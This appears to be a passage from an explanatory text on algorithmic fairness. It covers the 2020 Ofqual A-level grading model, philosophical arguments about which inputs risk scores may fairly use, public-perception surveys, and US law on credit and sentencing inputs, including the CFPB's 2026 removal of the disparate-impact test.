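English students take A level exams at about 18, and universities use the grades to decide whom to admit. When the government cancelled the exams in March 2020 because of the pandemic, it asked Ofqual, the exam regulator, to produce grades without them. Teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would have got and ranked their students in each subject. The teachers' grades were generous and would have raised the share of A*s, the top grade, from 7.7 percent in 2019 to 13.9 percent. *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension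 awards and extended project qualifications* (Ofqual, 2020) explains how Ofqual used schools' past results to lower the grades.

For each school and subject, the model began with the grades that earlier students had received, normally over the previous three years. It then adjusted them for how well this year's students had done in their GCSEs, the exams taken at about 16. For each grade the calculation was

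P = c + r(q − p)

Here c is the share of the school's past students who got that grade or better. q is the share expected from this year's group, and p is the share expected from the past groups, both based on the national relationship between GCSE and A-level results. The factor r shrinks the adjustment when many students have no GCSE results on file.

In Ofqual's worked example, 6.7 percent of past students had got an A*. This year's group had slightly better GCSEs, so the predicted share was 6.7 + 0.89 × (6.5 − 5.2), or about 7.9 percent. There were 35 students, so the top three in the teachers' ranking got an A*. About 3 percent of the group, or roughly one student, had to fail, so the student ranked last got a U, the failing grade. Small national adjustments followed.

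So a student's own work affected the grade only through the ranking. For a large group, the teachers' predicted grades played no part. The group's work over two years of A-level study could not increase the number of good grades available to it, so a student could move up only by displacing a classmate.

Ofqual tested the model on results from 2019. In 51 of 55 subjects, it came within one grade of the real result for more than 90 percent of students, leaving out schools with fewer than ten students in the subject. But an error of one grade can still lose someone a university place. Ofqual also assumed in the test that the ranking of students was correct, whereas in 2020 the ranking was the teachers' best guess.

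When students got their results on 13 August, 39 percent of the 718,276 grades were lower than the teachers' grades. The model had lowered 35.6 percent by one grade, 3.3 percent by two and 0.2 percent by three or more. It had raised about 2 percent. The share of grades at A or above still rose compared with 2019, but much more in some kinds of school than others:

| Type of school | 2019 | 2020 | Change in points |
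|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| State comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

Private schools benefited partly because Ofqual gave more weight to teachers' generous grades when a group was small. It did this because past results are an unreliable guide to how a handful of students will perform.

The government dropped the model on 17 August. Its announcement, *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades* (2020), cited "too many inconsistent and unfair outcomes" and anomalies that Ofqual had not anticipated, which had damaged public confidence. In *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual* (2020), Taylor apologised and promised every student the higher of the teachers' grade and the model's.

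Ofqual had anticipated some of the problems. In the House of Commons Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020), Taylor agreed that it had known about the disadvantage to large colleges. One MP asked about strong students at weak schools, whom Ofqual had estimated at about 0.2 percent of young people. Taylor replied that Ofqual had spent a lot of time on them, but finding them reliably required human judgement, so it had planned to rely on appeals. These students resemble Meehl's professor with the broken leg, because their teachers knew something about them that made the general pattern a bad guide.

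Taylor also defended the model, telling the House of Commons Education Committee that it had reduced the advantage of private schools. His claim is consistent with the table because he was comparing the model's grades with the teachers', while the table compares them with the previous year's. The committee's chair pointed out that at grade C and above, the model's results were 10.42 points below the teachers' for poorer students and 8.34 points below for richer ones. Ofqual answered that the final grades were what mattered, and that the gaps between groups had changed no more than in earlier years. Both sets of figures could be right if teachers had been more optimistic about poorer students.

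The model would have been open to another objection even if it had treated every group fairly on average. Taylor described 1,000 students who each have an 80 percent chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 of them would miss it in the exam. The model also denied some of them an A, though they had done nothing to lose it. Each could reasonably think of themselves as an A student, and Taylor concluded that it had been a "fundamental mistake" to think the public would ever accept the results.

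The A-level model used former students' results to limit how many good grades current students could get as a group. No student can change how others did in 2018, so the model fails Jorgensen's condition that people should be able to act to avoid the inputs that count against them. A bail score also uses other people's records, but it uses them to decide how much the defendant's own missed court date should count.

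The teachers' grades had a similar weakness, because some schools graded more generously than others and students had no control over that either. Ofqual had first advised ministers to hold the exams with students sitting further apart.

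## On what grounds should an input be ruled out?

People usually give one of four reasons for ruling out an input: the person could not choose it, an earlier injustice produced it, it does not cause the outcome, or using it fails to treat the person as an individual. These reasons often rule out the same inputs, but they lead to different conclusions about some of the most common ones, such as prior arrests.

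### Choice and control

Criminal law imposes burdens such as searches, detention and longer sentences, and Jorgensen holds that the state owes each person a fair share of them. A person may have to bear more than others because of conduct they are responsible for, but someone else's crime does not weaken their claim to be left alone, even if the two belong to the same demographic group. An input may therefore raise a person's burden only if people can deliberately control it and can know that it counts. If people cannot avoid part of the burden, the benefits to those same people must outweigh it.

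That last requirement suggests why age might be acceptable in a hospital but not at a bail hearing. A doctor considers a patient's age to choose a treatment for that patient, while a judge who considers a defendant's age may jail the defendant to protect somebody else. Jorgensen's argument is about criminal law, so it doesn't directly settle what a lender or an insurer may use.

Age and family history both fail the control condition. The COMPAS questionnaire, for example, asks whether a defendant's father or mother was ever arrested, which the defendant could not control.

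Prior arrests are harder to judge because they seem to record conduct but also depend on where the police patrol. Jorgensen rules out previous police contact, income, education and neighbourhood because they indicate disadvantage that people have little real chance of escaping. A conviction is more acceptable by this standard, because a law-abiding person can usually avoid one.

Dancy (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Equality*, starts from the value of choice rather than fair shares. Dancy argues that people have instrumental and non-instrumental reasons to want punishment to depend on their choices. One instrumental reason might be that people can stay out of prison by choosing well if they know that only their choices count. Dancy objects to risk scores that rise because of parental neglect, financial stress, experiences of domestic violence, or the criminality of friends or family.

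Age and family history fail this test as well. Even convictions may fail it, because Dancy counts an action as a choice only if the person had the knowledge and resources to pursue different options. A man who stole food when he had no money did choose to steal, but he had few alternatives. Applying the test strictly would require data on what else he could have done, which court databases don't record.

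One objection to the control condition is that nobody can draw the line between what people control and what they don't. Sabera (2025) points out in *Beyond “Fairness”* that COMPAS includes questions about defendants' values, their associates and how often they feel discouraged. Circumstances can influence these seemingly personal matters. Someone who grew up in a high-crime area is more likely to have friends with arrest records, and discrimination makes people feel discouraged. If every input can be traced back to circumstances, the control condition excludes all of them.

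Jorgensen can reply that the condition requires only that law-abiding people have a real chance of avoiding the input, not that they have complete control over it. Someone who grew up among thieves may still have a real chance of never being convicted of theft, but had no chance of growing up somewhere else. This reply preserves the distinction but leaves it vague, because it doesn't specify how good the chance has to be.

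Another objection is that people who know the inputs will game them. Jorgensen answers that gaming is harmful only if people can easily change the input without changing their real risk. A defendant who wants to keep missed hearings off his record has to attend his hearings, which is what the court wants.

However, a person's control over a factor is not enough to justify using it. The legal scholar Barbara Underwood argued in 1979 that officials should also avoid using controllable behaviour that people generally regard as private. Marital status, one of the factors Burgess studied for the Chicago parole tables, is partly a matter of choice, so a parole board that counted it would give prisoners a reason to marry.

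### Earlier injustice

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman has proposed a different ground, the duty not to compound injustice. Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, sets out and criticises the idea. On this view, someone who has been wronged has a claim that others not make the wrong worse. A decision-maker does so by treating the wrong, or its effects, as a reason to do something that leaves the victim even worse off.

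Domestic violence, one of the inputs on Dancy's list, is an example. Suppose a woman's partner beat her for years, and a court keeps her in prison longer because people with such histories reoffend more often. The court has turned the beatings into a reason for acting against her. Hellman's argument applies even if the violence did raise her risk of reoffending, so an accurate prediction does not answer it.

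The difficulty with a duty not to compound injustice is that it depends on history. Suppose two men left school early and now have the same risk of defaulting on a loan. Officials illegally shut one man's school because its pupils were Black, and lightning burned down the other's. Neither man is to blame and both have lost the same amount, yet only the first can say that a lender who counts his schooling compounds an injustice.

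A defender of Hellman can answer that the lender's own conduct differs in the two cases, because a lender who acts on the effects of someone else's wrongdoing becomes complicit in it, and a lightning strike involves no wrongdoing. Hellman also treats the duty as one reason among others, so the second man may have a claim on some other ground. But a lender's files seldom show why an applicant left school, so the duty would be hard to apply person by person.

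Eidelson prefers a forward-looking ground. Inequality that follows race or sex does damage that the same amount of inequality spread at random would not. Employers come to expect less of the disadvantaged group, and its members then have less reason to invest in skills, which confirms the expectation. Where people live and socialise mostly within their own group, each person's misfortune also reduces the help and contacts available to the others. Accurate predictions reproduce this pattern, and Eidelson thinks the objection would hold even if an all-knowing employer picked the candidates who would perform best. The objection would be just as strong if the pattern had arisen without wrongdoing.

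This objection is to a pattern of decisions, though, and doesn't show which inputs to exclude. Eidelson cites an argument by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that a decision-maker who cares about the make-up of the selected group should keep the most accurate prediction and change how it is used, for example by setting different thresholds for different groups. On that view, removing an input is only one way to change the pattern, and may be a poor one.

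### Does an input have to cause the outcome?

People often object that an input has nothing to do with the outcome. If they mean that it doesn't predict the outcome, data can show whether they are right. But some would still object to an input that predicts the outcome well if it plays no part in causing it.

There are two reasons to want an input to be a cause of the outcome it predicts. First, a correlation with no known mechanism behind it may disappear in a new setting. Hobos had a good record at Pontiac, for example, but not at Joliet. Second, a defendant can reasonably resent going to jail because of a fact that doesn't make anyone more dangerous.

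But a strict causal test would exclude too much. It would remove a defendant's own record of missed hearings, an input few people object to, because missing a hearing last year probably doesn't cause someone to miss one next month. More likely, something else causes both, such as having no car.

Relaxing the test to accept any input that shares a cause with the outcome would let in too many inputs. For example, heavy policing of a district can lead to the arrests of both a defendant and his friends, so the number of his friends with arrest records would pass.

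An input can also be unfair to use even if it causes the outcome. Unemployment may well cause theft, but employment status is one of the measures of disadvantage that worry Jorgensen. Sabera thinks predictions should not guide punishment or policing, but that governments may use algorithms to look for the causes of crime and then make policy to reduce them. If unemployment causes theft, for example, that is a reason to help people find work.

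Causal knowledge is still needed to tell whether a prediction will hold once people act on it. The pneumonia researchers needed it to see why asthma patients had survived. But a model could be safe to use in this sense and still rely on unfair inputs.

### Treating people as individuals

A statistical score is based on what happened to other people with similar records. Many people feel that this can never be enough, because something can be true of many people just like you without being true of you. If serious decisions must rest on what is true of the person, a statistical score is the wrong kind of evidence, whatever its inputs.

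An American appeals court reasoned this way in *United States v. Shonubi* (1997), a case Jorgensen describes. Charles Shonubi had smuggled heroin into the United States on eight trips, but the authorities knew only how much he was carrying when they caught him. The trial court multiplied that amount by eight to set his sentence. After Shonubi appealed successfully, prosecutors offered statistics on drug seizures from other people arrested at the same airport. The appeals court rejected those statistics too, because they concerned drug trafficking generally and not Shonubi.

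Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, argues that the intuition against holding someone liable on statistical evidence alone is weaker than it looks. In one of the two standard examples he discusses, 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and nothing identifies the one who didn't. The probability that any given prisoner took part is 99 percent, but most people would not convict him on that basis alone. In the other, a bus hits a woman who can't say which company owned it. One company runs 90 percent of the buses in the area, but many people think that figure isn't enough to hold it liable.

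People who reject such bare statistics would accept eyewitness testimony, which may well be wrong more than 1 percent of the time. Chiao points out that we trust eyewitnesses because of another generalisation, about how well people see and remember. A judge who detains someone for having a drug problem and no steady job is also generalising, about people with drug problems and no steady jobs. Researchers have tested the score's generalisations against data, while the judge's come from personal experience.

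The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson tried to use causation to decide which evidence to rule out. If a robber leaves DNA on a knife, the robbery caused the evidence, while statistics seem to have no such link to what the defendant did. But Chiao notes that the prison figure does have one. If the accused prisoner had stayed out of the attack, the figure would have been 98 attackers instead of 99.

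The Danish philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen doubts the ideal itself. According to Jorgensen, he argues that tailoring a decision more closely to a person can leave that person worse off. For example, a defendant with a long record of minor trouble might prefer a judge who knows less about him. Lippert-Rasmussen also argues that such tailoring can conflict with applying general laws equally to everyone.

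Jorgensen thinks the intuition tracks how easily new information would change our minds. One guard who remembered where the prisoner was standing could overturn the 99 percent probability, and it is reckless to harm someone on the basis of a belief that fragile. But this is an objection to having too little evidence. The remedy would usually be more facts about the defendant, so the objection gives little support to removing any.

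Eidelson's earlier work offers a version that does apply to inputs. As Sabera explains it, treating people as individuals means seeing their past decisions as their own and recognising that they can reflect and choose differently in future. Statistics are acceptable if they draw on relevant information about how a person has shaped his own life and leave room for him to change. Such information can include his own conviction but not his father's arrest. In practice this version rules out much the same inputs as the control condition.

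Sabera goes further and argues that predictions have no place in punishing anyone, even if every input is a free choice, because punishment must never exceed what a person deserves for what he has done. Ravid (2026), in *(Re)Individualizing Criminal Law*, also worries that risk tools have moved criminal law away from individual culpability, but he proposes a procedural remedy. He would give people in criminal cases a right to contest the algorithm and to speak.

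Much of this debate concerns verdicts, which are about past acts that someone could have witnessed, whereas bail decisions can depend on what a defendant will do next month. If the law lets judges consider future behaviour at all, they have to generalise from something, and the demand for individual treatment can at most help them choose what.

### A reason not to act on a reason

Even when one of these grounds justifies barring an input, the input may still predict the outcome, in which case a judge who disregards it is disregarding real evidence. In his 1975 book *Practical Reason and Norms*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz explained how that can be rational. He distinguished ordinary reasons, which count for or against an action, from exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons.

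In one of Raz's examples, Colin has promised his wife that he will base decisions about their son's education only on the boy's interests. If Colin sends the boy to an expensive school, Colin won't be able to leave his job and write a book. That remains a real reason against the school despite his promise, but he must not base his decision on it.

This is different from giving the promise a lot of weight, because a sufficiently important book could still outweigh it. Suppose a county thinks that using family history in its bail score is as bad as ten extra crimes a year. If using family history in a new model would prevent eleven, the county should start using it. But if the county treats its objection as exclusionary, preventing the eleventh crime doesn't change the decision.

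Courts do something similar when they refuse to hear reliable evidence because the police got it through an illegal search. An exclusionary reason can also be limited in scope. A judge might have to disregard a defendant's youth when estimating how dangerous he is but be free to consider it when deciding how much he is to blame. Because an exclusionary reason only bars people from acting for certain reasons, they can still know the excluded facts. A county could keep records of defendants' race to check how its score affects each group, or to neutralise race when building the score.

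Raz's idea explains what a ban does, but not whether a particular ban is justified. In Colin's case, the promise justifies excluding the book. One possible justification for banning an input is that people misuse certain facts. Eidelson quotes the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who defends bans on sex discrimination as a way to deliberately underuse generalisations about sex, because people tend to exaggerate and overuse them.

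That justification suits human judges better than models. A prejudiced judge may give sex too much weight, but a fitting procedure gives it the weight that best fits the data. That weight can still be wrong if the labels are biased, but correcting the labels would fix the problem. A permanent ban on an accurately weighted input needs another justification, such as past injustice or people's lack of control over the trait.

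Chiao would resist treating any such ban as absolute. He holds that the reason to favour accurate verdicts is "never defeated", though other values may outweigh it. Raz could agree that an excluded reason remains a reason and that something is lost by not acting on it. They would disagree about whether a large enough gain in accuracy could ever justify using the excluded input.

### Who pays for a ban?

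The argument against banning inputs is that worse predictions harm someone. Suppose a county has 200 defendants and room to detain 100. Half of the defendants have a feature associated with a 30 percent risk of a new arrest before trial, and the other half have a 10 percent risk. The judge has no other information.

| | Feature allowed | Feature barred |
|---|---|---|
| Detained, with the feature | 100 | 50 |
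| Detained, without the feature | 0 | 50 |
| New arrests among those released | 10 | 20 |
| Detained who would have had no new arrest | 70 | 80 |

The ban doubles the number of new arrests and puts ten more harmless people in jail. It helps 50 people with the feature, who are released, but 50 people without it are jailed in their place. If the victims of the extra crimes live mostly in the same neighbourhoods as the people the ban was meant to help, those neighbourhoods may be worse off overall.

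Sometimes a ban harms the people it was supposed to benefit. Eidelson imagines a bank whose accurate lending criteria exclude most Black applicants. If the bank relaxes the criteria and many of the new borrowers lose their homes, those borrowers may be worse off than if they had never borrowed. Eidelson accepts that in such a case the concern about patterned inequality could favour the original criteria. Hospital patients face a similar danger if a model that leaves out their age recommends the wrong treatment.

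Jorgensen replies that benefits to some people cannot make up for burdens on others. A lower crime rate doesn't compensate the person who sits in jail because of his age. But crime victims are separate people too, and a victim could also object to being harmed so that someone else is protected. So Jorgensen's case also depends on how much good the predictions do. She cites an audit in which only 20 percent of the people COMPAS marked as likely to commit a violent crime were later arrested for one. She thinks predictions are more promising for financial crime, where each offence has more victims and most suspects can easily bear some extra scrutiny.

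Sabera finds this "somewhat ad hoc" and objects that it would subject fraud to closer scrutiny and harsher treatment than more serious crimes such as homicide.

Excluding inputs could also make predictions less accurate. Jorgensen cites a 2018 study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid in which a formula with just two inputs, age and number of prior convictions, predicted at least as well as COMPAS, which can use up to 137 facts about a person. But her conditions rule out age. She accepts that the permitted inputs may predict too poorly to justify using them. If so, her argument against certain inputs becomes an argument against using risk scores for street crime at all.

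### Which inputs do people think are unfair?

Philosophers argue about which inputs are unfair, and researchers have also asked the public. Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, surveyed 576 Americans about ten kinds of information that COMPAS collects. People read an example question from its questionnaire for each kind and rated how fair it was to use the answers in bail decisions. These are the results for the 196 people recruited through Amazon's marketplace for online tasks. The remaining few percent gave a neutral rating.

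| Input | Fair | Unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of job and housing | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% |
| Neighbourhood safety | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | 23% | 70% |
| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% |

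The other 380 respondents, whom a survey firm chose to resemble the US population, ranked the inputs similarly but agreed with each other less. None of the ten inputs is a protected attribute, so people's objections go beyond race and sex. Most people shared Jorgensen's and Dancy's objection to family history. But most also accepted the job and housing input. Its example question asked how often the defendant had trouble paying bills, which is close to the financial stress that Dancy wants to exclude.

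The researchers thought eight properties of an input might explain these judgements. Three concern its quality as evidence: whether anyone can assess it reliably, whether it is relevant, and whether it is private. A fourth is whether people can choose to change it. The rest concern causes and effects: whether the input causes the outcome, whether using it creates a vicious cycle, whether using it harms protected groups, and whether belonging to such a group causes the input. In a pilot survey, people cited relevance in 74 percent of their answers, more often than any other property.

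In the main survey, respondents rated each input on all eight properties. A single formula could predict from these ratings whether a respondent would call the input fair, with about 88 percent accuracy in one sample and 87 percent in the other. The two properties related to discrimination did not contribute significantly to the prediction. People disagreed most about causes, such as whether an input makes someone more likely to breach bail. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that people reason alike about fairness and differ mainly over facts, which better data might settle.

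The survey can't establish that hopeful conclusion. People may call an input irrelevant because they already dislike it, and the formula would predict equally well if they did. Ratings of the properties hardly changed when the researchers left out the question about fairness, so the question itself probably didn't distort the ratings. But people can dislike an input without being asked whether it is fair.

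A related paper used public approval to choose a model's inputs. Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), asked 200 people about each of nine inputs from the Broward County data, this time including age, sex and race. People said whether each input was fair to use, whether it would be fair if it made predictions more accurate, and whether it would be fair if it led to more false alarms for one group than for another. Approval was higher when the input improved accuracy and much lower when it increased disparity. The fairness of a set of inputs is the share of people who accept every input in it:

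fairness(F) = (number of people who accept all inputs in F) / (number of people asked)

The researchers trained a model on each of the 512 possible sets of inputs and looked for the most accurate one at each level of fairness. When they required high approval, the best set contained little beyond the number of prior offences. When they allowed up to 55 percent of people to object, age, which was again both highly predictive and widely disliked, entered the best set. Other inputs dropped out, and accuracy rose sharply. Adding more inputs after that barely improved accuracy.

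Sets of inputs with high approval also had similar error rates for white and non-white defendants. This is partly because a model with almost no inputs gives nearly everyone the same prediction, whatever their race. The approved inputs also had little correlation with race in these data, which may not be true elsewhere.

The formula favours short lists, because a person who objects to any one input counts as rejecting the whole set. Suppose a model has ten inputs, and a different tenth of the public objects to each one. Every input has 90 percent approval, but nobody accepts all ten, so the set scores zero. A model with a single input that 45 percent approve of scores 0.45. The score also depends on who is asked. People who called themselves very conservative found the inputs fairer than people who called themselves very liberal did. A poll also counts many people who will never have a bail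 hearing, while Jorgensen wants a procedure that can be justified to each person who does.

A more recent experiment, in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), seems at first to show support for using age and sex but not race. In it, 234 people in the United States looked at 14 pairs of real defendants from Maryland. The two defendants in each pair had similar criminal records, but a model had rated one high-risk and the other low-risk, and participants said whether that was fair. One group saw only the criminal records, and each of the other three also saw the defendants' race, age or sex.

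| Shown to participants | Ratings of "fair" |
|---|---|
| Criminal record only | 54.0% |
| Record and race | 55.9% |
| Record and age | 58.5% |
| Record and sex | 54.2% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Nguyen and colleagues recommend considering age and sex but not race, mainly for legal and policy reasons. Their recommendation also concerns how to decide whether two defendants are similar enough that they should get the same result, rather than which inputs a model should use. If race counted as a difference, a test might treat a Black and a white defendant with identical records as dissimilar and fail to flag their opposite scores. When the researchers asked directly which facts a model should use, 91.5 percent of participants chose criminal history, but only 35.5 percent chose age, 17.5 percent sex and 6 percent race.

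These studies asked people to judge inputs and cases that the researchers had chosen. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) instead let 18 people without AI training write their own rules for a credit-rating model with 20 inputs. Ten of the 47 rules, written by nine people, banned certain inputs entirely. One participant excluded gender, foreign-worker status and telephone, although the law does not protect people without telephones. Another excluded telephone, gender and the purpose of the loan, because they thought only facts about a person's ability to repay should count. But this participant would have tolerated some use of age, because they considered some age groups riskier.

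Eight further rules limited how much an input could count. One participant wanted credit history to count more than any other input, and gender and age not to count at all, even if they stayed in the data. The software offered "does not contribute" as an option, which may have prompted some of these rules. The participants were 18 volunteers recruited through a university, so their answers can't show how common such views are.

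A yes-or-no survey misses a practical question about the rules. Someone who wants gender kept in the data but given no weight could be asking for neutralising or, without realising it, for exclusion, because fixing the weight at zero while fitting the model has the same effect as deleting the column.

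## Which inputs does the law forbid?

A law can list inputs that nobody may use, such as race, or it can leave the choice of inputs open and hold an institution responsible if its decisions burden one group more than another without a good enough reason. A list is easy to follow and check, because an inspector only has to look at what goes into the model, but it doesn't cover a permitted input that carries the same information as a forbidden one. Judging a model by its effects does cover such inputs, but an institution can't be sure in advance whether its model is legal, and somebody has to find out which group each person belongs to and decide which reasons are good enough.

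In American law, disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. A lender that deducts points from applicants' scores because they are women does this, even if the deduction makes the scores more accurate. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule burdens one protected group more than others, without sufficient justification. The idea comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the US Supreme Court ruled against a power company that required a high school diploma and passing scores on general aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black applicants than white ones, and the company couldn't show that the requirements were related to job performance. The Court did not need to find that the company had meant to discriminate.

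Suppose a bank's lending model relies heavily on income and approves 60 percent of men and 45 percent of women. A second model relies more on whether people pay their bills on time. It approves 58 percent of men and 54 percent of women, and its borrowers repay just as often. A law that only forbids using sex as an input allows both models. Under a disparate impact test, the bank would have to explain why it kept the first.

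### Regulation B and the list of forbidden inputs

US credit law used both approaches for almost 50 years. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned discrimination by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance, and the exercise of consumer credit rights. The Federal Reserve Board implemented the Act through Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has overseen for most lenders since 2011.

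The CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* prohibits lenders from considering race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, with some exceptions. Lenders also may not use statistics about how likely a category of people is to have children. They may ask whether an applicant has a telephone at home, but may not consider whether it is listed in the applicant's own name. Listings were usually in the husband's name, so a missing listing was a proxy for being a married woman.

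Regulation B also requires individual treatment of certain kinds of income. A lender has to judge the reliability of an applicant's part-time wages or pension from that person's circumstances, and may not discount the income because income of that kind is less reliable on average. A lender that doesn't want to investigate each case can count the income in full.

Age has a rule of its own. A credit score may use it if the scoring system is statistically sound and the lender keeps checking that it still works, but applicants aged 62 or over must get at least as many points as the most favoured younger group. Suppose these are the weights that best fit a lender's past cases:

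| Age | Best-fitting points | Points the rule allows |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 5 | 5 |
| 30 to 44 | 12 | 12 |
| 45 to 61 | 20 | 20 |
| 62 or over | 16 | 20 or more |

This rule resembles a monotonicity constraint, but it protects only older applicants. The lender can still give a 25-year-old 15 points fewer than a 50-year-old with the same finances.

A lender can also avoid part of the rule by using one scorecard for people in their twenties or younger and another for everyone else. The regulation does not treat the second card as scoring age, because it covers a wide range of ages that includes the elderly.

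The law restricts a loan officer who decides case by case more than it restricts the formula. The officer may use age only to interpret other facts. A short time in a job, for instance, means less if the applicant has just left school. This reverses the usual view that people can be trusted with inputs that are too dangerous for a model. The stricter rule for people makes sense if the main danger is that they exaggerate what age reveals about a borrower. Schauer defends bans on sex discrimination in the same way.

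### The end of the effects test

The Board added the second approach in 1977, in a footnote saying that Congress had intended an "effects test" like the one in *Griggs*. Under the official commentary, a neutral practice could be illegal if it disproportionately harmed a protected group. A lender could defend the practice on the ground that it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well in a less unequal way. One example was a minimum income for an overdraft, which might exclude more women than men but would probably be legal if income was demonstrably related to creditworthiness.

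In April 2025 a presidential order told federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. The CFPB proposed removing the effects test from Regulation B that November and adopted the proposal unchanged. It published the final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), in the Federal Register on 22 April 2026, effective 21 July. Regulation B now states that the Act does not provide for an effects test.

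The CFPB argues mainly from the Act's wording. The Act forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race and the other listed characteristics, and the CFPB reads that phrase as referring to the lender's reasons. By contrast, the employment law in *Griggs* covers actions that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker, and the Fair Housing Act covers those that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. In its 2015 *Inclusive Communities* decision, the Supreme Court gave such language "central importance" when it held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. The Board had relied only on the Act's legislative history, such as a 1976 Senate report saying that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices.

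The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. Some opponents pointed out that *Griggs* used the words "on the basis of" to describe disparate impact three years before Congress put them in the credit law. Others noted that punitive damages under that law depend partly on how intentional a violation was, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB answers that the damages clause may distinguish degrees of intent, such as deliberate and reckless conduct.

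Perhaps the hardest objection for the CFPB comes from *Inclusive Communities*. The Court held that a second section of the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, also allows disparate impact claims, although that section does not mention effects and reads much like the credit law. The CFPB replies that the section's exemption for property appraisers would be pointless without liability for effects, and that the credit law has nothing similar. But it concedes that the Court gave little explanation for this part of its ruling. Two federal appeals courts have accepted disparate impact claims under the credit law, though one of those decisions was later vacated on other grounds. Two more have assumed without deciding that such claims exist. None of the four courts closely analysed the statute's text.

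The two sides also disagree about how the effects test affects lenders. The CFPB worries that a lender trying to avoid unequal results will start making decisions by race, which would be disparate treatment and might raise constitutional problems. It adds that the test could burden AI developers and discourage models that would expand access to credit. Opponents say the proposal gave no examples of lenders balancing their results by race, and that intent is very hard to prove, especially when an automated model makes the decision. The CFPB answers that any such gap in the Act's coverage was Congress's choice.

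The CFPB's worry is reasonable if lenders respond by setting different thresholds for different groups. It applies less well to a lender that compares two models and picks the one with the smaller disparity. That lender has to know or estimate applicants' race or sex to compare them, but the model it picks can still treat any two applicants with the same permitted inputs alike.

### Deliberate proxies

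The new commentary still treats using a neutral input as discrimination, but only if the input functions as a proxy for a protected characteristic and somebody designed or applied it intending to advantage or disadvantage people because of that characteristic. This covers far fewer inputs than the ordinary meaning of "proxy", which doesn't depend on intent.

Suppose the invented bail score were a credit score. Excluding group membership doubled the weight of an Eastside address, though nobody intended it. Under the old test, an Eastside applicant could have pointed to the disparity and asked why the lender didn't use a score that gave the address less weight. Now the applicant has to show that somebody chose the address, or gave it that weight, to disadvantage group B.

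The law is less clear if the lender notices the shift and keeps the model because it is profitable. Knowing that an input disadvantages a group is different from using it for that purpose. Industry commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that statistical imbalances alone cannot prove disparate treatment, but the agency left the question to the courts.

The list of forbidden inputs may also interfere with neutralising. To neutralise race, a lender has to include it while fitting the model, but under the commentary no prohibited characteristic except age may be a variable in a credit scoring system. The lender could argue that each applicant's own race has no effect on the final score, but a court might reply that the lender considered race anyway. Some commenters wanted the CFPB to confirm that they could still estimate applicants' race to check their own compliance, but it declined to give guidance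 on that too.

The rule dropped the effects test but made the list stricter. The Act allows special credit programmes for people who would otherwise be refused. Under certain conditions, for-profit lenders could previously reserve such a programme for women or for members of a particular racial group. They may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies.

Lenders can't ignore effects altogether, because the Fair Housing Act still covers home loans and some states have their own disparate impact laws. The Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block New Jersey's rule, making much the same argument as the CFPB, that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

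The federal change also faces two lawsuits. The first began in Washington, D.C., on 27 May with the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). The plaintiffs say the rule would reverse decades of protections and allow discrimination against Black people, Latinos and other minorities, according to *Fair housing groups file lawsuit arguing a federal rule change removes protections* (Casey, 2026). The legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor reports that they did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case and that written arguments will continue into January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed the second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October. They claim, among other things, that credit discrimination persists in "new and disguised ways" in AI-based products (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump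 Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The new rule remains in force while the cases continue.

### Sex and poverty in criminal sentencing

The US Sentencing Commission writes guidelines for federal judges, and a 1984 law requires those guidelines to be "entirely neutral" as to offenders' race, sex, national origin, creed and socioeconomic status (28 U.S.C. 994(d)). Including socioeconomic status is unusual, since American law seldom prohibits discrimination against the poor. Under the next subsection, 994(e), the guidelines must also treat education, job skills, employment record, and family and community ties as generally inappropriate grounds for imposing or lengthening a prison term. Congress evidently saw that guidelines could leave out socioeconomic status and still send people to prison for being unemployed.

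"Neutral" could mean that the guidelines must ignore these characteristics, or that they must not affect some groups more than others. The Commission adopted the first meaning by declaring in a policy statement that the characteristics are not relevant to a sentence. The duty to be neutral applies only to the Commission's guidelines and policy statements, not to state courts or other federal agencies. The federal Bureau of Prisons, for example, decides which prisoners can earn earlier release using a risk tool that has separate scales for men and women.

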